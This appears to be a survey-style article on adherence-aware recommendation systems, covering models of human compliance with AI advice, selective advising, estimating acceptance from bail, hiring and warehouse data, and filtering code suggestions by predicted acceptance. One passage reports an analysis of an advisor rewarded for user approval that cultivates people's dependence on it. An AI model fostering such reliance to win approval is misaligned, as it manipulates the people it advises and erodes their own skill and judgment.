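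A person may also do something that is neither the advice nor their usual practice. For example, a driver may apply only part of a recommended acceleration. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore replaces the single number θ with a probability for every action, given the recommendation and the situation. This is more realistic, but it requires estimating far more probabilities.

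### Learning adherence during use

A designer rarely knows θ before people start using the advisor. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, estimate it along the way. Q-learning is a method for finding good actions without knowing how the environment works. It keeps a table with an estimate of Q for every state and action, and after each step it moves one entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow in that next state. The adherence-aware version uses

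θ̂ · (highest Q in the next state) + (1 − θ̂) · (Q of the usual action there)

where θ̂ is the share of recommendations that the person has followed so far. Faros and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the right values. They tested the method on simulated stock control in a shop and on the machine replacement problem, with a true θ of 0.7. It earned more than ordinary Q-learning or usual practice. When they varied θ, the advantage over usual practice was slight below 0.5 and clear above it.

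The method requires the designer to know the usual practice in advance and the person to have one fixed habit in each state. Even then, the count used to compute θ̂ is ambiguous when the advice matches the habit, because an observer can't tell whether the person followed the advice or ignored it. If the two match on half of the steps and the program counts all of those as acceptances, a person who follows 60% of the advice will appear to follow 80%.

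Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, avoid both problems by inferring the habits and the adherence together. Their assistant starts with a range of possible users, each with an acceptance probability and a set of habits. It then updates the probability of each one after every action. If a user has acceptance probability θ, the chance of seeing them do what the assistant suggested is

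θ + (1 − θ) · (chance that they would have done it anyway)

When a user would certainly have taken the suggested action anyway, this probability equals 1 for every θ, so the observation doesn't change the estimate of θ. To choose a suggestion, the assistant samples several possible users from its current beliefs, works out the best advice for each, and picks one at random.

Dieckow and Murena tested the assistant on simulated users crossing a grid to reach a target. The users were drawn to some landmarks and repelled by others. In an environment with strongly repellent zones, the assistant did significantly better than one that always suggested the best move for the task when acceptance was 0.3 or lower. It also matched an assistant that had the user's true parameters from the start. Performance suffered most when an assistant greatly overestimated acceptance.

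The paper also gives a two-step example in which a safe move earns 0.5 and a risky move leads to a choice between +1 and −1. The user normally plays safe but would choose at random after the risky move. Suggesting the risky move helps only if the probability of acceptance is above one half. This threshold is much lower than 0.83 because, after the risky move, this user chooses correctly half the time without advice. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) presents an earlier method that instead infers the biases that lead a person to reject good advice. In its experiments, simulated users earned more with this advice than when an assistant acted in their place.

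### Algorithms that can stay silent

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the advisor say nothing. The paper calls this option "defer", but the person makes every decision, so it is a form of selective advising. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, silence would add nothing, because recommending the person's usual action has the same effect. Silence matters here partly because the model assumes that a person who rejects advice always does something else. Suppose up is the right move in a game, and a player would make it 95% of the time unaided but accepts the advice "up" only 90% of the time. Giving that advice lowers the chance of the right move from 95% to 90%.

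The first algorithm, UCB-AD, is for a designer who knows how the environment works and what the person usually does, but not how often they accept each piece of advice. It starts by assuming that the person accepts all advice, and plans its recommendations on that basis. As rejections come in, it lowers its estimates of adherence but keeps them at the high end of the range consistent with the data. This optimism makes the algorithm try advice whose acceptance is uncertain. The approach works because higher adherence can never reduce the best achievable result, so optimistic estimates of adherence also give optimistic estimates of value.

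This algorithm's guaranteed limit on the number of episodes with clearly inferior advice grows with H², where H is the number of steps in each episode, compared with H³ for a comparable general-purpose method. The first users still bear losses while the algorithm learns. In the two-drug example, such an algorithm would recommend the new drug until its estimate of θ fell below 0.83, and every doctor who started the drug and kept to the full dose would add a loss of 20.

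The second algorithm, RFE-β, assumes no prior knowledge. The machine's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with recommendations as the actions, because the person's overrides are part of how the environment responds. The algorithm first explores widely, and can then use the data it collects to compute near-optimal advice for any penalty per recommendation or any limit on the average number of recommendations in an episode. The penalty resembles a reconciliation cost, except that it also applies to advice the person agrees with. With a penalty, the advisor makes a recommendation only where good advice from that point on would gain at least that much over leaving the person alone.

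Chen, Li and colleagues tested UCB-AD and RFE-β on a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird crosses a 7-by-20 grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. The first part of the map has mostly stars, the second mostly walls, and the third both. One simulated player chased stars and the other avoided walls. Both players accepted advice 90% of the time, except advice to climb two cells at once, which they accepted 70% of the time. UCB-AD learned good advice faster than a leading general-purpose algorithm. With a penalty of 0.3 stars per recommendation, RFE-β gave the star-chaser almost no advice in the first part and gave the wall-avoider none for most of the second. It learned where each player needed help without any labels for those places. However, these players had fixed habits, and their chance of accepting advice didn't fall as they received more of it.

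### Advice that changes later adherence

People may stop listening to an advisor that tells them what they already know. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) gives the example of a driver whose car warns her about collisions every day as she parks in her own garage. In the paper's model, adherence changes after each step, and the advisor takes those changes into account when choosing when to give advice.

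The person faces either a familiar situation, where they are always right, or an unfamiliar one, where they are right 30% of the time. The advice is always correct. The probability that the person follows it is their engagement, which changes as follows:

- Advice that the person didn't need reduces engagement by 30%.
- A mistake, or advice that prevents one, raises engagement by 30% of its distance from 1.
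- Silence when the person is right leaves engagement unchanged.

Five unnecessary recommendations in a row reduce engagement from 1 to 0.17. The advisor can't observe engagement directly and has to infer it from the person's successes and failures. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. Steyvers and Mayer solve it approximately by simulating several steps ahead from the advisor's current beliefs.

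In a demonstration with 100 steps, where the situation changed every 20, the person was right 91% of the time with planned advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The planned advisor stayed silent in familiar situations, so the person was still listening when the situation changed. In a broader set of simulations with the same basic settings, the figures were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so the gain over constant advice was three points instead of six. The gain was largest, at about six points, when engagement changed slowly, because a person who had stopped listening took longer to start again. If the person was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best policy was to advise at every step.

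These results depend on the rules for engagement, which Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested on people. The first rule is nearly the opposite of Amin and colleagues' rule, in which agreeing with people on easy cases makes them rely more on the advisor on hard ones. Lu and Yin's experiment supports Amin and colleagues on the direction of the effect, but its participants saw the model's answer every time, so it can't show whether silence would work better than agreement. An unneeded alarm in a car may also annoy people more than a matching label beside a photograph.

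Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expected that planning around changing adherence would be intractable in complex problems. Later work makes it manageable by reducing the person to one changing number. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, do this for apps that recommend a daily treatment, such as exercise. Each patient has an engagement level, which changes from day to day:

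next level = persistence × current level + effect of the recommendation + effect of following it + chance

A patient is more likely to follow the next recommendation when their engagement level is higher. Requests and exercise can each raise or lower that level, since a request can be a burden and exercise can either tire people or become a habit. The app learns these effects for each patient while it gives advice, and it can ask less of someone for a while so that they keep going. It measures engagement through daily questions, so it depends on patients answering them.

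Pulick and colleagues tested their algorithm on synthetic patients based on a trial that aimed to reduce sitting at work. Simple methods that accounted only for the immediate benefit were good enough for some types of patient. For others, planning ahead helped considerably, and the average shortfall in the worst cases was one-third to one-half that of the next-best method. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts for construction workers to rest or drink water, and treats a worker's current trust as the probability that they comply.

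The best evidence from real people comes from a related setting in *When To Seek Help* (2024), where a robot either collected an object by itself or asked its human supervisor for help. The team performed better when the robot's policy tracked the supervisor's trust than under the best policy that ignored it. The estimates also suggest that asking for help with difficult tasks could increase trust.

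Planning for later adherence can also give an advisor a reason to make people depend on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyses an advisor that is rewarded whenever the person approves of its advice. In one example, cultivating reliance becomes the best strategy when a session is extended from fifteen rounds to sixteen. The models of engagement above reward good outcomes instead of approval, but they also treat higher adherence as useful and do not penalize dependence.

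One such harm is the loss of skill. In *Designing Algorithmic Advice for Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri warn that a tool that makes a task easy may take away the practice people need to become good at it. Most of these models treat the way people usually decide as fixed. If a doctor's own judgment gets worse after years of following advice, the decisions she makes when she overrides it will be worse than those the designer measured at the start.

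## Estimating acceptance from past decisions

Records of people's past decisions with an advisor are the obvious source of data for an acceptance model. These records can be misleading because they usually show what the AI recommended and what the person finally decided, but not what the person would have decided alone.

### Agreement is not acceptance

Suppose a doctor's final decisions match the AI's recommendations in 80% of cases. It is tempting to say that she accepts 80% of its advice, but she would have made many of the same decisions without it. If she would have matched it in 70% of cases without seeing it, the advice could bring her round only in the other 30%, and it did so in 10%. Her acceptance rate is therefore

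(80 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 1/3

This assumes that the advice never moves her away from the recommended answer. If it did so in 5% of cases, it would have to move her to that answer in 15% to produce the same total, and her acceptance rate would be one half.

Confusing the two rates can turn a training objective upside down. Suppose people respond to an advisor as follows.

| | Match without advice | Match with advice | Acceptance rate |
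|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 94% | 95% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Hard cases | 55% | 70% | 15/45 = 33% |

Using the agreement rate as the probability of acceptance would give more weight to easy cases, where the advice changes almost nothing. Mahmood and colleagues instead give more weight to cases where people doubt themselves.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report both agreement rates for a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the arrestee's risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. For each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, the researchers chose at random whether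 the judge would see the scores and the recommendation. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), calls this the first field experiment of its kind.

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the PSA and in 69.9% without it, a difference of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. By the formula above, the judge accepted the advice in about 19% of disagreements, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 32%. Applying the formula to each recommendation separately gives 23% for "signature bond" and 15% for "cash bail", though that gap could easily be due to chance.

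### Recording the first judgment

An experiment like this gives an average. To see which recommendations a person accepted, the designer also needs the person's own judgment on each case. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that someone chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. Reliance is undefined when the two agree, because nobody can tell which one the person followed.

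In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a first answer before they saw the advice. Workplace software rarely collects a first answer. A coding tool, for instance, can log every suggestion a programmer accepts, but not what the programmer would have typed without the suggestion.

If people record a judgment before seeing the advice, a designer can estimate acceptance separately for good and bad advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements by who was right at first and whether the person then switched. In a hypothetical case, people might switch in 40% of the disagreements where they were wrong and 10% of those where they were right. Averaging the two rates would hide that they mostly reject bad advice.

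Guo and colleagues draw a related distinction between relying on an AI too much or too little and relying on it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 of each of two recognisable types. The AI is right on 35 questions of the first type and 10 of the second. A person who accepts half of the AI's advice could get very different results depending on which half they accept. Accepting all of it on the first type and none on the second gets 35 + 40 = 75 questions right, while accepting a random half on each type gets 25 + 25 = 50 right on average.

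However, people asked for a first judgment have already done the work and may have become attached to their answer, so they may accept advice at a different rate than people who see the advice first. Some would also have changed their minds on a second look without any advice. Researchers can measure how often that happens with a comparison group that answers twice and never sees the AI's advice.

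The first judgment may not stay independent of the AI either. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used a screening tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. The researchers noticed that repeated use could shift the answers participants gave before they saw the advice. If people learn to answer as the AI does, first judgments will understate its influence.

If a person's judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation wasn't recorded, one substitute is to predict it. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) fits a decision tree to each person's past decisions and then lets the person correct the rules, because one person's decisions are usually too few to fit the tree well. Prediction errors can look like acceptance. Suppose an AI and a person disagree on 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the person never switches to the AI's answer. A model that predicts the person's judgment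 correctly 90% of the time would identify 270 of those disagreements, but it would also wrongly predict disagreement in 70 of the 700 cases where the two agree. In those 70, the final decision matches the AI's recommendation, so the person appears to have accepted it in 70 of 340 predicted disagreements, or 21%.

### Overrides, silence and fixed rules

People often override advice because they know something that isn't in the data. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. But overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, where the merchants probably had more information than the tool, which had little sales history to use.

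This hidden knowledge distorts an acceptance model even if the acceptance rate itself is correct. Suppose a lender's model recommends denying loans to 100 bakeries with identical data. The loan officer learns in her interviews that 40 of them have just won a large contract, and she approves those. Of the 40 she approves, 36 will repay, and 14 of the other 60 would have repaid. She has therefore accepted 60% of the recommended denials. A designer who assumes a 60% chance of acceptance in every case would expect the lender to lose 30 of the 50 good borrowers by following the advice. The lender actually loses 14, so the designer might withhold advice that does much less harm than the acceptance model implies.

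When a system gives advice only in some cases, past decisions also don't show how people would respond to advice in the others. Radiologists accepted 48% of the safety-net alerts in the German mammography study, but those alerts concerned only highly suspicious images. A designer who lowered the alert threshold could not use that figure to predict how radiologists would respond to alerts about mildly suspicious images.

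Even an advisor that covers every case may never have given different advice in similar cases. Apart from some serious cases, the formula in Dane County recommends a signature bond if the scores for missing court and for new crime are both below 5 out of 6, and cash bail otherwise. Two arrestees with the same scores therefore get the same recommendation, which statisticians call a lack of overlap. The experiment varied whether the judge saw the recommendation but not the recommendation itself, so it contains no case in which the judge saw "signature bond" for an arrestee with a score of 5.

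Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, deal with this by considering every pattern of outcomes that fits both the data and some limits on how outcomes vary between similar cases. They then look for the rule that does best under the least favourable of these patterns. They found that the PSA's violent-crime score could safely classify more arrestees as low risk if the assumed harm of a violent crime was low enough. For the bail recommendation, the data were too noisy, so the method kept the existing rule. This caution protects people from rules based on wrong guesses about outcomes, but it can leave a designer with no new rule to try.

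A cut-off can also serve as a natural experiment. Arrestees just below and just above it may be nearly alike but get different recommendations, so a jump in the judge's decisions at the cut-off is probably due to the advice. The 2024 paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues cites several studies that use such cut-offs, or the gradual introduction of an algorithm across courts. But the estimate applies only to cases near the cut-off, and on a six-point scale, arrestees who score 4 and 5 may not be very alike.

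### When only some outcomes are visible

To tell whether accepting the advice was wise, the designer needs to know how each decision turned out. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody finds out what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. Similarly, a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

Missing outcomes can also affect acceptance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model in which a doctor must act, for example by taking a biopsy, to learn whether the machine was right. Even a rational doctor may therefore never discover how good the machine is and may keep overriding it.

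Randomly showing or hiding the advice solves part of the problem. Suppose that in each group of 100 arrestees, 80 would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this number, but random assignment makes it roughly equal in the two groups. If the judge gives bonds to 60 of these people without the PSA and to 64 with it, the number who face bail unnecessarily falls from 20 to 16. Researchers can observe the 60 and the 64, so they can tell that the number fell by four without knowing the 20 or the 16.

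With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. They also estimated that always following the recommendation would have led to cash bail for more people who didn't need it. The judge therefore had good reason to resist some of the advice, and stubbornness alone doesn't explain the low acceptance rate.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a less favorable conclusion about judges. They developed quasi-experimental methods, which use accidental variation instead of a planned experiment, to assess overrides in bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Both findings may be right, because the Dane County results come from one judge and one rather harsh formula. A designer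 therefore has reason to estimate the quality of overrides separately for each person and each advisor.

A company can also estimate the value of overrides, which acceptance rates don't measure, by blocking some of them and comparing the outcomes. In a field experiment with 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues blocked some of the price changes that employees proposed. To limit the business risk, they blocked only changes that they expected to do badly, so the comparison can't show the value of the other changes.

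### Recommendations as instruments

McLaughlin and Spiess build their method on an idea from economics. Suppose a lottery offers some unemployed people a place on a training course, and not all the winners accept. Economists call the lottery an instrument because it changes who takes the course but does not otherwise affect earnings. They can use it to estimate the course's effect on the earnings of people who took it because they won. In McLaughlin and Spiess's setting, the recommendation corresponds to the lottery and the final decision corresponds to taking the course.

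For each case, the researchers consider what the person would decide after each possible recommendation and after none. For example, a hiring manager might decide differently if advised to hire a candidate, advised to reject them, or given no advice.

| Response | Sees "don't hire" | Sees nothing | Sees "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores | Own decision | Own decision | Own decision |
| Complies | Doesn't hire | Own decision | Hires |
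| Defies | Hires | Own decision | Doesn't hire |
| Changes | Opposite of own decision | Own decision | Opposite of own decision |

Estimating acceptance from past decisions requires two main assumptions. The exclusion assumption is that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. It fails if, say, a manager who hires someone against the advice then supervises that person more closely. The monotonicity assumption is that a recommendation never pushes the manager in the opposite direction, which rules out defying and changing. Two facts then describe the manager's behaviour on a case: the decision she would make without a recommendation, and whether she complies.

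A recommendation changes the outcome only if the manager complies and would otherwise have decided differently. The average quality of the applicants can therefore be a poor guide to what to recommend. Suppose 100 applicants look the same to the algorithm, and 60 of them are good. A good hire is worth 1 and a bad hire −1, so an algorithm that made the decision itself would hire them all. The manager, who knows more, would hire 50 of them on her own, 45 of whom are good. The 50 she would reject include 15 good applicants and 35 bad ones.

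If she always followed the recommendation "hire", it would do harm by adding all of those 50 people to the payroll, for a change of 15 − 35 = −20. If she followed it only for 20 applicants she was unsure about, 12 of them good, it would help, for a change of 12 − 8 = 4.

Randomising recommendations can reveal this difference. If the advisor recommends "hire" for one random group of such applicants and shows nothing for another, the selective manager hires 70 out of 100 in the first group and 50 out of 100 in the second. The recommendation changed 20 decisions and raised the total value by 4, so the average value of a changed decision is 4/20 = 0.2. The data still can't show which 20 applicants were hired because of the recommendation, or what would happen if she hired the applicants she rejects regardless of the advice.

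### The hiring experiment in full

In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, someone who made the best use of either the applicant's role or personality type alone would be right 76% of the time. The researchers tested the two algorithms described earlier and two others that gave no recommendation for some types. Each of the four is the best choice under a different assumption about people.

| Algorithm | Advice on engineers | Decisions without advice | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Right decisions |
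|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | – | – | 69.5% |
| Predictive | Followed | Random | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire | 76.2% |
| Complementary | Ignored | Random | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire | 81.6% |
| Triage | Followed | Sensible | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary Triage | Ignored | Sensible | Don't hire | No advice | Hire | Don't hire | 80.1% |

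All four assume that people follow the advice they get on applicants for other roles. With a perfectly rational participant, Complementary Triage would have led to one mistake in 25 decisions. Real participants made about five, and did no better with it than with the simpler Complementary algorithm. Without advice, they tended to hire in proportion to the share of good applicants for a role rather than always making the choice more likely to be right, which makes withholding advice less useful.

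Of the 961 participants who had an algorithm, 376 wrongly answered at least one question about how it worked. The differences between algorithms were clearer among those who answered every question correctly.

McLaughlin and Spiess then use the experiment to design a new rule. For each personality type, they pick the recommendation from whichever group made the most accurate decisions about that type. This requires the further assumption of invariance, which means that people respond to a given recommendation in the same way whatever rule produced it. The resulting rule is identical to the Triage algorithm.

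The paper's own results give a reason to doubt the invariance assumption. If it held, a rule that combined the best recommendation for each type would be at least as accurate as any other rule in the experiment. But participants who used Triage, which was built this way, were right 78.8% of the time, 2.8 points less than those who used Complementary. The standard errors were 0.8 and 0.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is more plausible that people interpret the same recommendation differently under different rules. A designer who combines the best parts of old advisors should therefore test the new advisor as a whole.

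### Choosing for the worst case

Before an advisor exists, the designer may have only decisions that people made without one. McLaughlin and Spiess propose a maximin rule, which selects the recommendations with the best worst-case result across all patterns of compliance that fit the data and a few assumptions. These include that the decisions people make for themselves don't get worse once the advisor is there, and that people comply at least occasionally when they would have been wrong.

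The important assumption is that people are at least κ times as likely to comply with a recommendation when their own decision would be a mistake as when it would be right. If κ = 1, compliance may be unrelated to whether their own decision would be a mistake.

Suppose both kinds of mistake cost the same, and consider the applicants of one type whom people reject on their own. Let m be the share of these rejections that are mistakes. If people comply with probability q when they are right and κq when they are wrong, recommending "hire" corrects κq · m mistakes per applicant and creates q · (1 − m) new ones. It helps when

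m > 1/(1 + κ)

The same test applies to "don't hire" among the applicants whom people accept. If both recommendations pass, the rule picks the one with the larger guaranteed gain, and if neither passes, it recommends nothing. McLaughlin and Spiess call this learning from mistakes.

The participants without an algorithm provide the data. They rejected about a third of the applicants of each type.

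| Type | Rejections that were mistakes | Hires that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 43% |
| B | 52% | 7% |
| C | 58% | 8% |
| D | 100% | 0% |
| E | 53% | 36% |

With κ near 0, the rule only recommends hiring type D, because every rejection of a type D applicant was a mistake and the advice can do no harm. At κ = 1, the bar is 50%, and the rule recommends hiring types B to E. At κ = 2, the bar falls to 33% and the rule adds "don't hire" for type A, which gives the Predictive algorithm. Both recommendations now meet the bar for type E. The rule chooses "hire" at first, but above a κ of about 4, "don't hire" has the larger expected gain, because people hire twice as many of these applicants as they reject. The result is then the Complementary algorithm, which did best in the experiment.

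A designer with these data would thus have found the best algorithm only by assuming that people are at least four times as likely to comply when they are wrong as when they are right. The data could not have confirmed this assumption, since nobody in this group received advice. Even a small trial that recorded people's judgments before they saw the advice would help, because it would show how often they switch when they are wrong and when they are right. If those rates were 40% and 10%, κ would be 4.

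The calculation also uses the true quality of every applicant, including the rejected ones. The game's designers knew this, but an employer or lender usually doesn't.

### Models that predict acceptance

A designer can fit a model that predicts each response instead of preparing for the worst. *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?* (Wang, Lu and Yin, 2022) divides the decision into two steps. The person first judges how good each option is (the utility) and then picks one (the selection). Wang and colleagues compared many combinations of assumptions about these steps to find the one that best fitted real behaviour.

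They found that people's own judgment and confidence influence both steps, and that people distort confidence when judging how good an option is. Adoption of the AI's advice also varied with the stakes of the decision. If people read confidence accurately and always picked the better option, they would follow the threshold rule of Bansal and colleagues.

A small example shows what each step adds. Suppose a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one loses 1, and solving takes no effort. The AI's confidence is 0.9 and the person's is 0.75, so accepting is worth 0.8 and solving is worth 0.5. Under the threshold rule, the person always accepts. Suppose instead that selection is noisy, and that an option which looks better by g gets picked with probability

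1 / (1 + e^(−5g))

The gap of 0.3 then gives an acceptance probability of 82%. If the person also reads 0.9 as 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the probability falls to 62%.

This kind of model treats each decision as a separate weighing of costs and benefits. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin argue that reliance can also depend on feelings such as trust, which change with experience. They use a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes from one step to the next and affects what the person does. The robot study *When To Seek Help* uses a version with two states, high and low trust. Trust after each trial depends on earlier trust, the robot's action, and the trial's difficulty and outcome.

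Suppose a person accepts 90% of recommendations when trust is high and 40% when it is low, and the designer thinks both states are equally likely. The predicted acceptance rate is 65%. After one rejection, the probability of high trust falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 14%, and the predicted rate for the next recommendation falls to 47%. With a fixed-rate model, one rejection would hardly change the prediction.

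Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, extend prediction to different forms of AI assistance. Their framework describes how each form changes the weight people give to the information in front of them. They also found that people with different cognitive styles respond differently to the assistance.

The models of trust and of nudges both predicted real people's behaviour better than the alternatives researchers tried. They are harder to compare with each other because they predict different things from different inputs. For example, the reaction model of Vodrahalli and colleagues requires people's initial confidence to predict whether they will adjust their answer at all, while a model of trust requires each person's decisions in order. Many workplaces could supply a record of those decisions but not a measure of initial confidence.

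High accuracy can also be misleading. If final decisions match the AI's advice in 90% of cases, a program that always predicts a match is right 90% of the time without using any information about when people accept advice. A fairer test uses only the cases where the person's first judgment differed from the advice. The designer should also check that the predicted probabilities are accurate, since the objectives multiply losses by them.

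### Predicting overrides in Alibaba's warehouses

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides the best field evidence that predicting acceptance can improve advice. In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, workers receive instructions from an algorithm on which items to pack in which box and in what order. Workers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

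Grand-Clément and Pauphilet explain that the algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress, so workers who knew this could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. Other workers couldn't or didn't want to follow the instructions exactly, and may have used a larger box to avoid the effort of a tight fit.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict when a worker would switch to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time by 4.5%.

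The saving in time is more convincing than the reduction in overrides, because any advisor can reduce overrides by recommending what people already do, whether or not that is a good idea. However, packing time doesn't include the extra cost of buying and shipping larger boxes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet object that the adjustment is ad hoc, since it changes the instructions after the algorithm has chosen them instead of accounting for people's likely response when choosing them.

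The predicted probabilities also seem to have been too high. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the new algorithm targeted orders with more than a 50% predicted chance of an override, but under the old algorithm workers switched to a larger box for only 29.5% of the targeted packages. The gap may be due to a difference in how overrides were counted for the two figures. It may also be because developers often train models on an artificially large share of rare events, which inflates the predictions.

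This error didn't matter much for choosing which packages to target, because the model still found packages with an unusually high rate of switching. It would matter under a rule like that of Wolczynski and colleagues, where an advisor should contradict an expert only if p(2q − 1) exceeds the reconciliation cost, with p the probability that the expert accepts the advice and q the probability that the advice is right. Suppose q is 60% and the reconciliation cost is 0.12. If the advisor estimates p at 50%, it calculates a benefit of 0.10 and stays silent, even though the true p of 70% gives a benefit of 0.14, which makes the advice worth giving.

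## Code suggestions chosen by predicted acceptance

Code editors record responses to advice more thoroughly than most workplaces do. As a programmer types, an assistant such as GitHub Copilot or Cursor uses a language model to predict the next piece of code and shows it, often as grey text at the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept the suggestion, and perhaps edit it afterwards, or reject it by pressing Escape or typing something else. The software can log every response. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers can therefore study acceptance without running a separate trial.

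### When a suggestion is worth showing

In the model of Bansal and colleagues, advice that the person ignores costs nothing. A code suggestion takes time to read even if the programmer rejects it. Let v be that reading time, w the time it would take to write the code by hand, and e the time the programmer spends checking and correcting the code after accepting it. If they accept with probability p, showing the suggestion saves on average

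p · (w − e) − v

The assistant should therefore show it only when

p > v / (w − e)

This is selective advising with a charge for every suggestion shown, not only for those that contradict the person.

Suppose a suggestion takes 4 seconds to read, the code would take 20 seconds to write, and the programmer spends another 3 seconds on it after accepting. Each acceptance saves 17 seconds, before subtracting reading time, so the display threshold is 4/17, or about 0.24. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance saves 0.4 × 17 − 4 = 2.8 seconds on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 2.3 seconds.

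The logs are a good source for p but much less informative about e, because the checking after an acceptance looks like ordinary work.

### How long programmers spend checking

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured this hidden work. They had 21 programmers work on a coding task with Copilot for up to 20 minutes. Each participant then watched a recording of their session and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or verifying a suggestion.

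Verifying suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, and writing new functionality took 14%. Checking and editing suggestions together took 34.3%. Most participants felt that Copilot had made them faster, but nobody did the tasks without it, so the study can't show whether the suggestions saved time overall. The study also used Copilot as it was in August 2022, and 11 of the participants had never used the tool before.

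Programmers often accepted a suggestion before properly checking it, which Mozannar and colleagues call deferring thought. Some did so to see the code with syntax colouring, and others to see what Copilot would suggest next.

| | Checked before accepting | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Average checking time before accepting | 4.0 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Average checking time in total | 7.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
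| Chance that the programmer edits the code later | 18% | 53% |

A designer who timed only the period before acceptance would miss almost four-fifths of the time programmers spend checking deferred suggestions. In the example above, raising the later work from 3 to 12 seconds would raise the display threshold from 0.24 to 4/8 = 0.50. Yet programmers accept nearly every suggestion they defer checking, so these suggestions look like the best ones in an acceptance log.

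What the programmer is doing also affects the probability that they accept a suggestion. Participants accepted 34% of all suggestions, but only 11% of the 234 that appeared while they were writing instructions for Copilot. An acceptance model based only on the suggested code would not account for this difference.

### Filters and delays

The same researchers later built a filter that uses a series of models to predict acceptance and hides suggestions that are unlikely to be accepted. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on past data from 535 programmers, the filter could have avoided generating 13% of the suggestions and hidden 25% of those generated. Programmers had rejected 95% of the suggestions it would have hidden. A 5% chance of acceptance is far below the threshold in the example, so hiding them looks sensible, but a test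 on past data can't show how people behave when they see fewer suggestions.

De Moor and colleagues ran live tests at JetBrains, a company that makes code editors. One of their models determines whether to request a suggestion, using signals such as typing speed. A second model, the filter, takes the finished suggestion as input and determines whether to show it. The table gives the effect of adding the filter.

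| Language | Acceptance rate | Share of code written by completion |
|---|---|---|
| Java | +46.5% | −9.6% |
| Python | +32.9% | −14.0% |
| Kotlin | +47.6% | −13.9% |

The changes in acceptance rate were statistically significant and the falls in completed code were not, though each group had only 62 to 151 people.

A filter can produce this pattern without improving any suggestions. Suppose programmers accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, and a filter hides 40, of which they would have accepted 3. They now accept 27 of 60, so the acceptance rate rises by half, from 30% to 45%, while the number of accepted suggestions falls by 10%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how long programmers take to read the suggestions. If each accepted suggestion saves 17 seconds, as before, then losing three loses 51 seconds. Hiding 40 suggestions saves 160 seconds if each takes 4 seconds to read, but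 only 40 seconds if programmers dismiss each in 1 second, and the acceptance rate is 45% in both cases.

The model used to decide whether to request a suggestion blocked about 20% of the requests it saw, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think this is because people changed how they worked, which created new opportunities for suggestions.

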